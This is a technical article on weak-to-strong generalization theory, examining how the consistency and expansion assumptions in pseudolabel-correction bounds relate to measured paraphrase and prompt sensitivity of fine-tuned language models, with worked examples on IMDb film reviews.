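# Paraphrase and prompt sensitivity of fine-tuned language models as a test of the consistency assumption in weak-to-strong guarantees

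## What do correction guarantees assume about the student?

In weak-to-strong training, a developer fine-tunes a capable pretrained model, the strong student, on labels from a weak teacher, which is a less capable model or sometimes a crude rule. The literature calls these labels pseudolabels because some of them are wrong. The student never sees the true labels, but it often ends up more accurate than its teacher, including on the inputs that the teacher labelled. This effect is called pseudolabel correction, and several theorems guarantee it under stated assumptions about the data and the student.

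Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained strong student models on labels from weaker teacher models, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They compared three accuracies: the teacher's, the student's, and that of the same strong model trained on true labels. The "performance gap recovered" is the student's gain over the teacher divided by the gain from training on true labels, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means the student did as well as the model trained on true labels. On language benchmarks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half the gap. Results were much poorer for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

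The fraction also depends heavily on the training method. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a base model with 4 billion. Two human researchers reached a fraction of 0.23 after a week of trying published methods, and a team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain disappeared in production.

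Why should a student improve on its teacher at all? Burns and colleagues saw that a strong model could simply learn to imitate the teacher, errors included. Their hope was that pretraining had already given it a good representation of the task, so that the weak labels only had to elicit what it knew. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned a version of this intuition into error bounds. In their account, correction happens when the student cannot fit the teacher's mistakes without making additional errors elsewhere. That in turn depends on whether the student gives similar inputs the same label. (Other theories derive correction without any notion of similar inputs.)

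### The film-review example

Lang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a classifier that sorts IMDb film reviews into positive and negative. Their teacher is a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. The rule covers only 6% of reviews and mislabels some of them. For example, a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden" gets a positive pseudolabel.

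The first student is a bag-of-words classifier, which adds up one weight per word and ignores word order. It can fit the pseudolabels perfectly by putting a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else, so the training loss does not favor any other solution. In the experiment, the student reproduced the teacher on the covered reviews, where both were right on 89.5% of the negative ones and 67.1% of the positive ones. It classified every review that had no pseudolabel as negative. The same kind of classifier reached 84.9% accuracy over all reviews when trained on true labels, so the student's failure here does not come from an inability to classify reviews.

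The second student is a linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model that converts texts into vectors, with similar meanings close together. "An incredible burden", "a burden" and "a horrible burden" have roughly the same vector. A linear classifier that labels the first positive will tend to label the others positive too, but many reviews like the third have a correct negative pseudolabel. Fitting the teacher's mistake therefore reduces the student's accuracy on the teacher's correct labels. This student was right on 95.5% of the covered negative reviews, less than half the teacher's error rate there. On the covered positive reviews it scored 69.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.6 points across five training runs, so the results don't establish correction for that class. Over all reviews it scored 81.8%, compared with 50.1% for the bag-of-words student.

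The evidence is narrow because it comes from one dataset and one very coarse teacher, and the students are linear classifiers on fixed vectors, whereas most weak-to-strong experiments update the language model itself. But the example isolates the effect of the representation, since both students were trained on the same pseudolabels and only the one whose representation groups paraphrases together improved on them.

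### Neighbourhoods, flip rates and expansion

To state this as a theorem, Lang and colleagues define "similar" formally by giving each input x a neighbourhood N(x), the set of inputs that count as its close variants. The only formal requirement is that neighbourhoods are symmetric, so if x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′. Their two examples are the set of inputs whose vectors lie within a fixed distance of the vector for x and, for text, the set of fluent paraphrases of x. Their own experiments use the outputs of a paraphrase model. Paraphrase sensitivity, which researchers have measured in language models for other reasons, is therefore directly relevant to the theorem's assumption.

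For a classifier f, the flip rate at x is the probability that a random neighbour gets a different label from x:

r(f, x) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) | x′ ∈ N(x) )

If a review has 20 equally likely paraphrases and the classifier changes its label on two of them, the flip rate is 0.1. The flip rate doesn't depend on the true label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong label to a review and all its paraphrases has a flip rate of zero.

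An input is η-robust for f if r(f, x) ≤ η, where η (eta) is a tolerance between 0 and 1. The review above is η-robust for η = 0.1 but not for η = 0.05. With η = 0 no neighbour at all may change the label, which is the standard called adversarial robustness. The fraction of inputs that miss the tolerance is the non-robust share:

ρ = P( r(f, x) > η )

The consistency condition requires ρ to be small for the trained student. For pseudolabel correction, ρ is calculated only over inputs that the teacher labelled, and separately for each true class. A student could therefore meet the condition on negative reviews but not on positive ones.

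Experiments more often yield an average over inputs than a share above some threshold. The average disagreement is

γ = E[ r(f, x) ]

the probability that a random input and a random neighbour of it get different labels. Markov's inequality, an elementary fact about averages of non-negative quantities, connects the two: ρ ≤ γ/η. If a student disagrees with itself on 3% of input–paraphrase pairs and the tolerance is 0.1, at most 30% of inputs can be non-robust. The real share may be far lower, since the inequality covers the worst way of spreading the disagreements over inputs.

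Expansion, the other main assumption, concerns how the teacher's correct and incorrect labels sit relative to each other. Take all covered inputs of one true class, say the negative reviews. Call those with a correct pseudolabel "good" and those with a wrong one "bad". The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every subset U of the good inputs that makes up more than a fraction q of them obeys

P( N(U) | bad ) > c · P( U | good )

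where N(U) collects all neighbours of members of U. With c = 0.5, any set holding 80% of the good reviews must have neighbours among more than 40% of the bad ones. The theorem does not need this for every conceivable subset. It is enough that it holds for the sets a student of the given kind could produce, namely the good inputs on which that student is both correct and η-robust.

Lang and colleagues estimated c for the film reviews. A paraphrase model rewrote mislabelled reviews without either trigger word, and GPT-4 then paraphrased the results to include the correct one. For example, "an incredible burden" became "a burden" and then "a horrible burden". The smallest values they found were 0.85 for negative reviews and 0.50 for positive ones. They searched heuristically over a handful of trained students, so the true minimum could be lower.

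Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) build on these definitions in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*. They suggest that in ordinary data, such bridges between good and bad inputs could come from inputs that contain both an easy pattern, which the weak teacher can use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The teacher labels these inputs well because of the easy pattern. The student can learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to inputs that contain only the hard pattern, where the teacher mostly fails. In the film example, a review that says "horrible" and also complains of checking the time every five minutes would be one such input.

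### Why the guarantee needs both

The core of the proof starts with the good inputs on which the student is correct and consistent. Expansion implies that their neighbours include a sizeable part of the bad inputs, which the teacher mislabelled. Consistency implies that the student gives those neighbours the same label as the good inputs. That label is correct because all of these inputs belong to one true class, so the student corrects the teacher's errors on them. The share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects is at least c times the share of good inputs on which the student is correct and η-robust. If c = 0.5 and the student is correct and robust on 90% of the good inputs, it must correct at least 45% of the teacher's errors.

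Consistency alone does not guarantee accuracy. A classifier that labels every review negative is useless, yet its flip rate is zero everywhere, so ρ and γ are both zero. The theorem excludes it by also requiring the student to fit the pseudolabels reasonably well, which this classifier fails to do because it contradicts every correct label the teacher gave to positive reviews.

A student can fit its teacher well and be perfectly consistent without correcting the teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher labels every Spanish-language review positive, and neighbourhoods contain only paraphrases in the same language. A student that learns to do the same matches the teacher exactly and never changes its label under paraphrase. It corrects none of the teacher's errors on negative Spanish reviews, because none of those reviews has a correctly labelled neighbour. Expansion therefore fails, with c equal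 to zero.

The bag-of-words student has the opposite problem. The mislabelled review, about the incredible burden, does have a correctly labelled neighbour, the one about the horrible burden. But this student gives the two reviews different labels, so the correct label does not carry over to the mislabelled review.

### From co-training to average-case robustness

The consistency assumption dates back to Blum and Mitchell's *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (1998) and has since been weakened in stages. The paper considers examples that come with two separate descriptions, or "views". For a web page, one view is the words on the page and the other is the words in hyperlinks that point to it. Blum and Mitchell assumed that each view is enough to classify the page, so the correct classifiers for the two views agree on every example that can occur. They also assumed that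 the views are statistically independent given the true class. Under these assumptions, a weak classifier on one view can supply labels for a learner on the other, because its error acts as random noise for that learner. In their experiment, co-training with 12 labelled and 776 unlabelled pages cut the combined classifier's error from 11.1% to 5.0%.

Lang and colleagues show that this is a special case of their theory, in which the teacher sees only the first view, the student sees only the second, and two inputs are neighbours when they share the second view. The student cannot tell neighbours apart, so its flip rate is zero at every input. This would be a strange requirement for a language model. One would have to delete from each text whatever the teacher had used, here the words "incredible" and "horrible", and the remaining words would have to be independent of the deleted ones given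 the sentiment. A fine-tuned language model reads the whole text, and nothing in its architecture prevents it from relying on the words the teacher used.

Blum and Mitchell expected even the best pair of classifiers to disagree occasionally, and they left open how far one could relax the requirement of full agreement. They also noticed the problem that constant classifiers, which label every example positive or every example negative, satisfy their agreement condition too.

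The next version allowed exceptions. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, a paper that first appeared in 2020, replaced the two views with small transformations of a single input, such as slight distortions of an image. Their measure of inconsistency is the fraction of inputs for which at least one permitted transformation changes the label. In the terms above, η is zero and ρ may be positive. The consistency does not have to arise by luck, because their training objective penalises inconsistency directly while fitting the pseudolabels. (For the setting with no pseudolabels at all, they add a constraint that every class be predicted often enough, which shuts out constant classifiers.)

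*A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) uses the same worst-case measure, but as a hard constraint. Among all classifiers whose inconsistency stays below a fixed limit, its method picks the one closest to the teacher. As the limit shrinks to zero, so does the student's error, however inaccurate the teacher is, provided that in each subpopulation of the training domain the teacher picks the right label more often than any wrong one by some margin.

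This standard is demanding but natural for images and small distortions. For text and paraphrases it is nearly unattainable, because a single odd wording can disqualify an input. If a model changes its label on just 1% of paraphrases, independently of one another, a review with 100 paraphrases has a 63% chance of containing at least one that flips, and most reviews have far more than 100. Real flips are surely not independent, and the figure would be lower if they cluster on a few difficult inputs. Still, each paraphrase added to the neighbourhood makes a worst-case standard harder to meet. Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels also doesn't penalise inconsistency, so nothing pushes the student towards this standard.

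Lang and colleagues relaxed the assumption for much this reason. Students improve on their teachers in practice without any adversarial training, so a theory that requires adversarial robustness does not describe them well. Their more general theorem lets η be positive. Most inputs must then get the same label as most of their neighbours, but every input may have some neighbour that gets a different label. This weaker assumption about the student requires a stronger one about the data. A correct label may now fail to reach a few neighbours, so correcting the mislabelled inputs must not depend on those few. The theorem therefore replaces expansion with "robust expansion". It weights each link between a set and its neighbours by how probable the two inputs are, and requires the set to still have many neighbours after the removal of any links that together carry at most a fraction η of the total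 weight.

Only this last version could conceivably hold for a fine-tuned language model. With η = 0.1, the student has to keep its label on at least 90% of the paraphrases of a typical review, weighted by how common each paraphrase is. The guarantee can still hold if some reviews miss this threshold, but they enter the error bound through ρ, with a weight that depends on how often the teacher is wrong.

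## How much inconsistency can the guarantee absorb?

The consistency condition requires the non-robust share ρ to be small, but it does not specify how small. That depends on the error bound, where ρ is one term among several. Lang and colleagues prove the bound for one true class at a time, and within that class only for inputs that the teacher labelled. Besides ρ and the expansion parameter c, the bound depends on the teacher's error rate α, which must be below one half, and on e, the fraction of these inputs on which the student disagrees with the pseudolabel. The student's error on the true labels is at most

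[e − α(2c′ − 1) + 2c′αρ] / (1 − 2c′α), with c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

Here c′ is a rescaled c. It equals 0 when c is 0 and 1 when c is 1, and is slightly larger than c in between.

The theorem requires the data to satisfy robust expansion with parameters c, q and η, where q is again the fraction of the good inputs above which a set has to expand. It also requires that the inputs on which the student contradicts the pseudolabel or is not η-robust make up at most 1 − q − α of the total.

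### Steps of the proof

The proof first checks that expansion applies to the student at hand. On a good input the pseudolabel is the true label, so a student that agrees with the teacher there is correct. The precondition on the student therefore leaves at least a fraction q/(1 − α) of the good inputs on which it is correct and η-robust. That is more than q, so the set is large enough to expand. (The published proof multiplies by 1 − α at this point where it should divide, but the conclusion survives the correction.)

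Next comes the step that uses consistency. Every input in this set keeps its label on all but a fraction η of its neighbours. If one deletes every link across which the student changes its label, at most a fraction η of the weight disappears, and robust expansion covers exactly this case. The remaining links still reach more than c times as large a fraction of the bad inputs, and the student's correct label carries over to all of these. Write u for the share of the teacher's errors that the student corrects, m for the share of good inputs that the student gets wrong, and ρ_g for the non-robust share among good inputs. Then

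u ≥ c(1 − m − ρ_g)

The rest is bookkeeping. With two classes, the student disagrees with the pseudolabel on the good inputs that it gets wrong and on the bad inputs that it gets right. Its errors are the good inputs that it gets wrong and the bad inputs that it fails to correct. Comparing the two gives

student error = e + α − 2αu

With more than two classes, the left side can only be smaller, since a student may replace one wrong label with another. The theorem follows from inserting the lower bound on u and using the fact that e limits m. Lang and colleagues reach the same expression by a longer derivation.

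The student does better than its teacher exactly when 2αu exceeds e, that is, when it corrects a share of the teacher's errors greater than e/(2α). The proof uses consistency only on good inputs, so a student can change its label on paraphrases of reviews that the teacher mislabelled without weakening the guarantee. The theorem's ρ also counts those reviews, which makes it somewhat stricter than the argument needs.

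### Bounds and measured errors on film reviews

Lang and colleagues calculated the bound for the film reviews, with the keyword rule as teacher and the SentenceBERT classifier as student. They trained the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the pseudolabelled reviews, and used the pseudolabels on the other 20% to decide when to stop training. They did not tune any settings or use true labels in training.

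To estimate c, they generated one paraphrase for each mislabelled review. For each of the five students, they divided the share of these paraphrases that the student labels correctly by the share of good reviews that it labels correctly, and they took the smallest ratio as the estimate. They used a classifier trained on true labels to check that each paraphrase kept the sentiment of the original, although it misclassifies 10.6% of reviews.

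| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error α | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expansion c | 0.848 | 0.497 |
| Student's disagreement with pseudolabels e | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Bound on the student's error, with ρ set to 0 | 0.05 | 0.37 |
| Student's measured error | 0.04 | 0.35 |

The figures for e and the measured error are described as the worst of the five runs. For negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error, which implies that the student will improve on the teacher, and it did. For positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error, and in the worst run the student was less accurate than the teacher. The shares of corrected errors show why the classes differ. On negative reviews, the student must correct more than 55% of the teacher's errors to be more accurate than the teacher, and expansion with perfect consistency guarantees that it corrects 82%. On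 positive reviews, it must correct more than 44%, but the guarantee is 37%.

The table's figure for the student's worst-case error on labelled negative reviews looks wrong, because it is lower than the mean of 4.5% reported elsewhere in the paper. Given the spread between runs, the worst run's error must have been about 5% or higher, which is at or above the bound. This would not refute the theorem, because the calculated bound is incomplete.

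Lang and colleagues explain in their appendix that they ignored the robustness term when computing the bounds, to concentrate on expansion. They also report no flip rates for the student. The experiment therefore gives some evidence about expansion but none about consistency. The close match between bounds and errors doesn't show consistency either, because any positive ρ only raises the bound, and a student that was non-robust on 40% of the reviews could have produced the same table.

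### Putting the non-robust share back

With the robustness term restored, the bound for negative reviews is about

0.05 + 0.23ρ

The bound on the student's error stays below the teacher's error of 0.11 as long as ρ is below about 0.26. The theorem therefore guarantees some correction until the student is non-robust on roughly a quarter of the labelled negative reviews. The precondition on the student is also met at this value of ρ, provided q is at most 0.51.

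The general limit follows from setting the bound equal to α. The theorem guarantees correction when

ρ < 1 − α − e/(2c′α)

For positive reviews, the right-hand side is about −0.07, so even a perfectly consistent student gets no guarantee. The shortfall is small, and such a student would get the guarantee if either it disagreed with fewer than 26% of the pseudolabels instead of 29%, or the expansion were above 0.56 instead of 0.50.

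These limits are sensitive to small changes in the inputs. For negative reviews, using the teacher's unrounded error of 0.105 instead of 0.11 lowers the limit from 0.26 to 0.23. The form of the theorem matters more. The simplified bound in the body of Lang and colleagues' paper comes to about 0.09 + 0.28ρ for negative reviews, so the guarantee ends at a ρ of 0.07.

The guarantee allows less inconsistency when the teacher makes more errors. In the most favourable case for expansion, c is 1. If the student is also always right, it disagrees with the pseudolabels as often as the teacher errs, so e equals α. The limit on ρ is then ½ − α, which is 0.39 for a teacher that errs on 11% of inputs, 0.17 at 33%, and 0.05 at 45%.

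The guarantee is also much more fragile for reviews the teacher did not label, which make up 94% of the data here. Lang and colleagues prove a separate bound for these reviews. It requires, among other conditions, that e plus the non-robust share of unlabelled inputs be less than c(1 − q − α), where c now measures expansion from the unlabelled reviews to the good ones. They measured this expansion at 0.16 for negative reviews, so even with q at zero, the theorem applies only if fewer than about 2% of the unlabelled negative reviews are non-robust. For positive reviews, the measured expansion is 0.75 and the limit is about 21%.

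### How other bounds weight inconsistency

The tolerance of a quarter is a product of this particular theorem. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved a bound in which inconsistency costs far more, and Lang and colleagues adapted it to their own setting for comparison. In the adapted version the student's error is at most

2(qα + ρ) + e − α

The weight on ρ is 2, compared with 0.23 for negative reviews above. In Lang and colleagues' simplified bound, the weight is 2α/(1 − 2α), which is below 2 whenever the teacher's error α is below one third.

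The gap comes from what each proof must assume about a non-robust input. In the proof described above, a non-robust good input only reduces the share of the teacher's errors that the student is known to correct. Those errors are a fraction α of the inputs, so the effect shrinks with α. Wei and colleagues' argument allows for the student being wrong on every non-robust input, and two of its steps each add the share of non-robust inputs to the bound.

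The adapted bound also requires more of the data, because it uses expansion in the opposite direction, from the student's mistakes on bad inputs to good inputs. This expansion must exceed α/(1 − α). On negative reviews, Lang and colleagues measured 0.17, just above the required 0.12. With these figures, the bound can guarantee correction only if ρ is below about 0.02. On positive reviews, they measured 0.32, below the required 0.49, so the bound does not apply.

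The original result of Wei and colleagues gives ρ a weight of 2c/(c − 1). Their c is on a different scale, the size of a set's neighbourhood relative to the set itself, and it must exceed 3, so the weight lies between 2 and 3. For a teacher with an error of 0.11, their theorem allows a c of at most about 9. If the student again disagrees with 12% of the pseudolabels, the bound is about 0.04 + 2.2ρ, which guarantees correction up to a ρ of 0.03. Their ρ is also the stricter worst-case share, with η at zero.

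Shin and colleagues' theorem about inputs that contain only the hard pattern keeps the condition. They measure the non-robust share on a narrower set, the correctly labelled inputs that contain both patterns. They give this share a weight of 2cε₂, where ε₂ is an upper rate of teacher error on inputs without the easy pattern. The expression has the same structure as e + α − 2αu, with ε₂ in place of α. But ε₂ is large by design, because the teacher cannot use the hard pattern. With ε₂ at 0.4 and c at 0.85, the weight would be 0.68, about three times the figure for negative film reviews.

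### From average disagreement to a limit

If a researcher has measured only the average disagreement γ, Markov's inequality, ρ ≤ γ/η, turns the limit on ρ into a limit on γ. With η at 0.1, keeping γ below about 0.026 guarantees that ρ stays below 0.26 on negative reviews. This means the student's predictions can differ on up to about 2.6% of review–paraphrase pairs.

A higher γ does not show that the student fails, because γ could be several times higher with ρ still under 0.26 if the flips are concentrated on a few reviews that flip almost every time. ρ is certain to be too large only when γ exceeds about 0.33. When γ is between 0.026 and 0.33, determining whether ρ is too large requires the flip rates of individual inputs, not just their average.

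Raising η to 0.2 doubles the limit on γ to about 0.05 if c stays at 0.848. But that value of c measures ordinary expansion, where η is zero. Robust expansion can be much lower, and it falls as η grows.

This is because expansion has to hold even after removing links worth a fraction η of the set's total weight, and that total includes links to other good inputs and to unlabelled inputs. If the links to bad inputs make up no more than a fraction η of the total, one can remove them all, and c is zero. With a tolerance of 0.1, c can therefore be above zero only if more than 10% of the neighbours of good inputs, weighted by probability, are inputs that the teacher mislabelled.

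Mislabelled reviews probably make up far less than 10% of the paraphrases of correctly labelled film reviews. They make up only about 0.9% of all negative reviews, so they would have to be more than ten times as common among those paraphrases to exceed 10%. There is little reason to expect that, since a natural paraphrase of a review that says "horrible" will rarely say "incredible". The connecting paraphrases that Lang and colleagues generated show that such paraphrases exist, but not that they are common. Restricting neighbourhoods to reviews that the teacher labelled would raise the proportion, but at best to somewhere near the teacher's error rate if mislabelled reviews are no more common among paraphrases than elsewhere.

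A simple model gives a rough size for the effect. Suppose the teacher labels every input, and mislabelled inputs are all equally well connected and appear among the neighbours of correctly labelled ones in proportion to their overall frequency α. Removing links that carry a fraction η of the weight can then cut off a fraction η/α of the mislabelled inputs, so c is at most 1 − η/α. With α still at 0.11 and e at 0.12, the limits are as follows.

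| Tolerance η | Largest possible c | Limit on ρ | Limit on γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.003 |
| 0.025 | 0.77 | 0.20 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | none | none |

At a small η, Markov's inequality makes the limit on γ strict. At a large η, weak expansion leaves little tolerance for ρ. The best compromise is an η near 0.025, where the student can give inconsistent answers on about 0.5% of pairs, roughly a fifth of the 2.6% calculated above. The model is artificial, and real neighbourhoods could be better or worse connected. But it suggests that 2.6% is optimistic, because that figure requires expansion at η = 0.1 to be as strong as Lang and colleagues measured at η = 0.

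### A student that copies its teacher

Consider a student that reproduces every pseudolabel. It is right on all good inputs and wrong on all bad ones. Suppose it were η-robust on more than a fraction q of the good inputs. By robust expansion, its correct labels would then carry over to some of the bad inputs, and it would be right on those. This contradicts the assumption that it copies every error. So if robust expansion holds, a copying student must be non-robust on at least a share 1 − q of the good inputs. (This presupposes that the student is able to represent the teacher's labelling, because expansion only has to hold for sets that a possible student could produce.)

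The same reasoning applies to students that copy most of the teacher's errors. Rearranging the inequality for u shows that the non-robust share of the good inputs is at least 1 − m − u/c, as long as the set is large enough to expand. If c is 0.848, a student that corrects 20% of the teacher's errors and gets 2% of the good inputs wrong must be non-robust on at least 74% of the good inputs.

Expansion therefore ensures only that a student that imitates its teacher will be inconsistent. A capable student could still imitate its teacher, and the theorem excludes this by assuming the consistency condition. Because that condition already contains much of the theorem's conclusion, it matters whether fine-tuned models satisfy it.

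The argument also implies that if expansion holds for the sets produced by a student that copies the teacher, the teacher itself must be non-robust on most of the inputs it labels correctly. Such a student gives the same labels as the teacher, so the two have the same flip rates on labelled inputs. The keyword rule is non-robust in this way, since changing one word can reverse its label. If a weak teacher labelled paraphrases consistently, mistakes included, no input it labelled correctly would have a paraphrase it labelled incorrectly, so the student's correct labels could not spread to the inputs the teacher got wrong.

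For the same reason, a low average disagreement is not enough. Suppose the teacher labels every input, neighbourhoods are equally large, and 1% of the neighbours of good inputs are mislabelled. A student that copies this teacher gives different labels to the two inputs in about 1.8% of pairs, which is below the limit of 2.6%, yet it corrects none of the teacher's errors. The theorem still holds, because with so few links to bad inputs, c is zero at η = 0.1. A measured γ supports the guarantee only together with a value of c for the same neighbourhoods and η.

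## How do sensitivity measurements translate into the condition?

Studies of prompt sensitivity rarely report ρ or γ. Most report accuracies under different prompts, and those that report disagreement measure it in several incompatible ways, sometimes under the same name. Some of these figures put limits on γ, but very few provide any information about ρ.

### Accuracy gaps and cancelling flips

The most common sensitivity measurement is the performance spread, the highest minus the lowest accuracy of one model over a set of equivalent prompts. The accuracy gap between two prompts is a lower bound on how often the model's answers differ. Let a be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the first prompt, and b the share it gets right only with the second. The accuracies differ by |a − b|. The answers differ on at least a + b of the questions, because a right answer and a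 wrong answer to the same question cannot be identical, and a + b is never smaller than |a − b|. For example, a model that scores 80% with one prompt and 73% with the other gives different answers to at least 7% of the questions.

Equal accuracy on the original and reworded questions, however, does not show that a model is consistent. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, and after rewording it gets 10 of those 80 wrong and 10 of the other 20 right. The accuracy gap is 0, but the flip rate is 20%.

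*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where rewording questions changed many grades but left accuracy the same. The study graded answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and compared the grade for each question's original wording with the most common grade across all its wordings. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open-weight model, scored 16.9% either way on 385 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but the two grades differed on 23% of the questions. The published rates imply that 22 questions went from correct to another grade and 22 went the other way. The remaining 45 changes were between incorrect and not attempted, which do not affect accuracy.

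With more than two prompts, the spread depends only on the two most extreme ones, whereas γ is an average, so one bad prompt among many can produce a large spread. If k prompts have a spread of S, the average disagreement between two of them is at least 2S/k, because any third prompt's disagreements with the two extremes must add up to at least S. A spread of 20 points over 10 prompts therefore guarantees only that the average disagreement is at least 4%.

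Some studies give the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts instead. If the accuracies are roughly normally distributed, two random prompts differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a standard deviation of 3 points implies a disagreement of at least 3.4%. The true disagreement can be many times higher because unrelated flips largely cancel in the accuracy. If any two wordings disagree on 10% of the questions in a 1,000-question test, and flips on different questions are independent, the standard deviation is only about 0.7 points. A longer test would reduce the standard deviation further without changing γ.

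### Disagreement between pairs of wordings

Pairwise disagreement is the share of pairs of equivalent wordings that get different answers. It equals γ if the test samples inputs and wordings in proportion to how often they occur in the data.

Many tests instead compare one "original" wording with its paraphrases, which can give a lower figure. Suppose every review has 20 equally common wordings and the student gives one of them a different label from the other 19. Starting from a typical wording, the flip rate is about 5%. Starting from the odd one, it is 100%. Averaged over all wordings, γ is 10%, so a test that always starts from a typical wording reports about half of γ. (In this example only 5% of inputs exceed a tolerance of 0.1, although Markov's inequality would allow all of them to.)

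Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, defined a measure that is easy to convert. Their paraphrastic consistency, P_C, is the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two paraphrases of the same problem. If θ is the model's accuracy over the paraphrases of one problem, a random pair contains one right and one wrong answer with probability 2θ(1 − θ). Averaging over problems gives

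P_C = 1 − 2E[ θ(1 − θ) ]

When there are only two possible labels, 1 − P_C is the pairwise disagreement. The formula also shows that accuracy constrains it only loosely. At 80% accuracy, the disagreement can be anything from 0 to 32%. It is 0 if the model gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest, and 32% if the model gets 80% of the wordings right on every problem.

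One of the models tested was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, fine-tuned to judge whether a new sentence strengthens or weakens a hypothesis. On one dataset its accuracy was 84.6% and its P_C was 90.1%, so its answers differed on about 10% of pairs of wordings of the same problem. The true figure is slightly higher, because a calculation from θ includes pairs that match a wording with itself, which always agree. Each problem has eight wordings, so multiplying the disagreement by 8/7 corrects for this.

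*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) uses the variation ratio, which is the share of wordings that do not get the most common answer. If its average is v, the pairwise disagreement lies between v and 2v. The published values are not estimates of γ, however, because the paper changed parts of the input automatically and did not check that the true label stayed the same.

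When a question has more than two possible answers, P_C and other measures based on correctness understate label flips, because a model can replace one wrong answer with another. Faghih and colleagues measured disagreement in both correctness and answers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. LLaMA-3 8B got 30% of the problems right. Its responses to two random wordings of a problem differed in correctness 11% of the time but gave different answers 45% of the time. For GPT-4.1, which got 94% right, the figures were 3% and 5%.

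This understatement matters less for the theorem, because the proof uses the student's consistency only on inputs the student gets right, where any change of label is a change from right to wrong. The rate at which correct answers become incorrect after rewording is therefore informative even with many labels. The overall correctness flip rate is less useful because it also counts wrong answers that become right.

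### Sets with at least one flip

The split-set rate is the share of questions for which a set of equivalent wordings yields at least two different outcomes. It depends on how many wordings the researcher tries. If an input has a flip rate of r and flips are independent, the probability that at least one of k paraphrases flips is

1 − (1 − r)^k

The table shows three imaginary students, each with an average disagreement γ of 2%.

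| | Every input has a flip rate of 2% | 10% of inputs have a flip rate of 20% | 2% of inputs always flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split-set rate, 1 paraphrase | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 5 paraphrases | 9.6% | 6.7% | 2% |
| 10 paraphrases | 18% | 8.9% | 2% |
| 50 paraphrases | 64% | 10% | 2% |
| ρ at η = 0 | 100% | 10% | 2% |
| ρ at η = 0.1 | 0% | 10% | 2% |

As the number of paraphrases grows, the split-set rate rises towards ρ at η = 0, which is the share of inputs with at least one flipping neighbour. It does not estimate ρ at any positive tolerance. The first student would have a very high split-set rate after 50 paraphrases, yet it fully satisfies the condition at η = 0.1. A split-set rate of s with k paraphrases shows only that γ lies between s/k and s. With eight paraphrases and a rate of 40%, γ could be between 5% and 40%.

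The term "flip rate" can refer to either kind of figure. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tests models that answer questions about chest X-rays. It defines the flip rate as the share of questions on which at least one paraphrase changes the answer, but its main results table gives rates per paraphrase. MedGemma-4B's rate on one dataset is 6.7% per paraphrase. With an average of 2.7 paraphrases per question, its split-set rate could be from roughly 7% to 18%.

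The comparison with the most common outcome, which Faghih and colleagues call the mismatch rate, is more informative about ρ. If the most common outcome differs from the outcome for the original wording, at least half of the wordings must disagree with the original. If flips are independent, an input with a true flip rate of 10% would show this many flips among eight paraphrases only about once in 200 cases. The mismatch rate is therefore close to a lower bound on ρ at η = 0.1 for the original wordings. By this measure, Qwen-3 1.7B was non-robust on at least about 23% of the TruthfulQA questions.

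An upper bound requires estimating each input's own flip rate, which takes many paraphrases. With five paraphrases, the smallest nonzero flip rate one can observe is 20%. With 50, an estimate near 10% still has a standard error of about 4 points. A tolerance of 0.025, the best compromise in the simple model of expansion above, would require several hundred paraphrases per input.

### Which rewordings and inputs count

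Measured disagreement is relevant to the condition only if the variations tested occur in the data. The theorem of Lang and colleagues weights neighbours by how common they are in the data, so a format that never occurs there has no weight, however badly the student reacts to it. If every input reaches the student in one fixed template, changing the template tests something the theorem does not cover.

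Many sensitivity results therefore don't translate directly into the condition. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested language models that grade other models' outputs, rewording the instruction to the judge but keeping the text under evaluation identical. This variation is relevant if the people using a student phrase the instruction themselves, but not if a developer trains and deploys the student with a single instruction.

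Measured consistency also depends on the mix of rewordings. Sadanandan and Behzadan found flip rates of 6–8% for synonym replacements, but 25–35% for changes such as "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?". The same model's overall flip rate could therefore vary severalfold with the proportion of each type. Machine-generated paraphrases may also be too easy a test. Srikanth and colleagues' RoBERTa models were more consistent on them than on human paraphrases in three of four datasets.

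The inputs must also be representative. Srikanth and colleagues chose problems across the whole range of model confidence, which made hard ones far more common than in the original data. In the RoBERTa example, the disagreement was 25% on the chosen problems and 10% after reweighting to match the original test set. A rate measured on a collection of difficult questions therefore can't be used as γ. The sample should also match the inputs that ρ covers, which are those the teacher labelled, taken one true class at a time.

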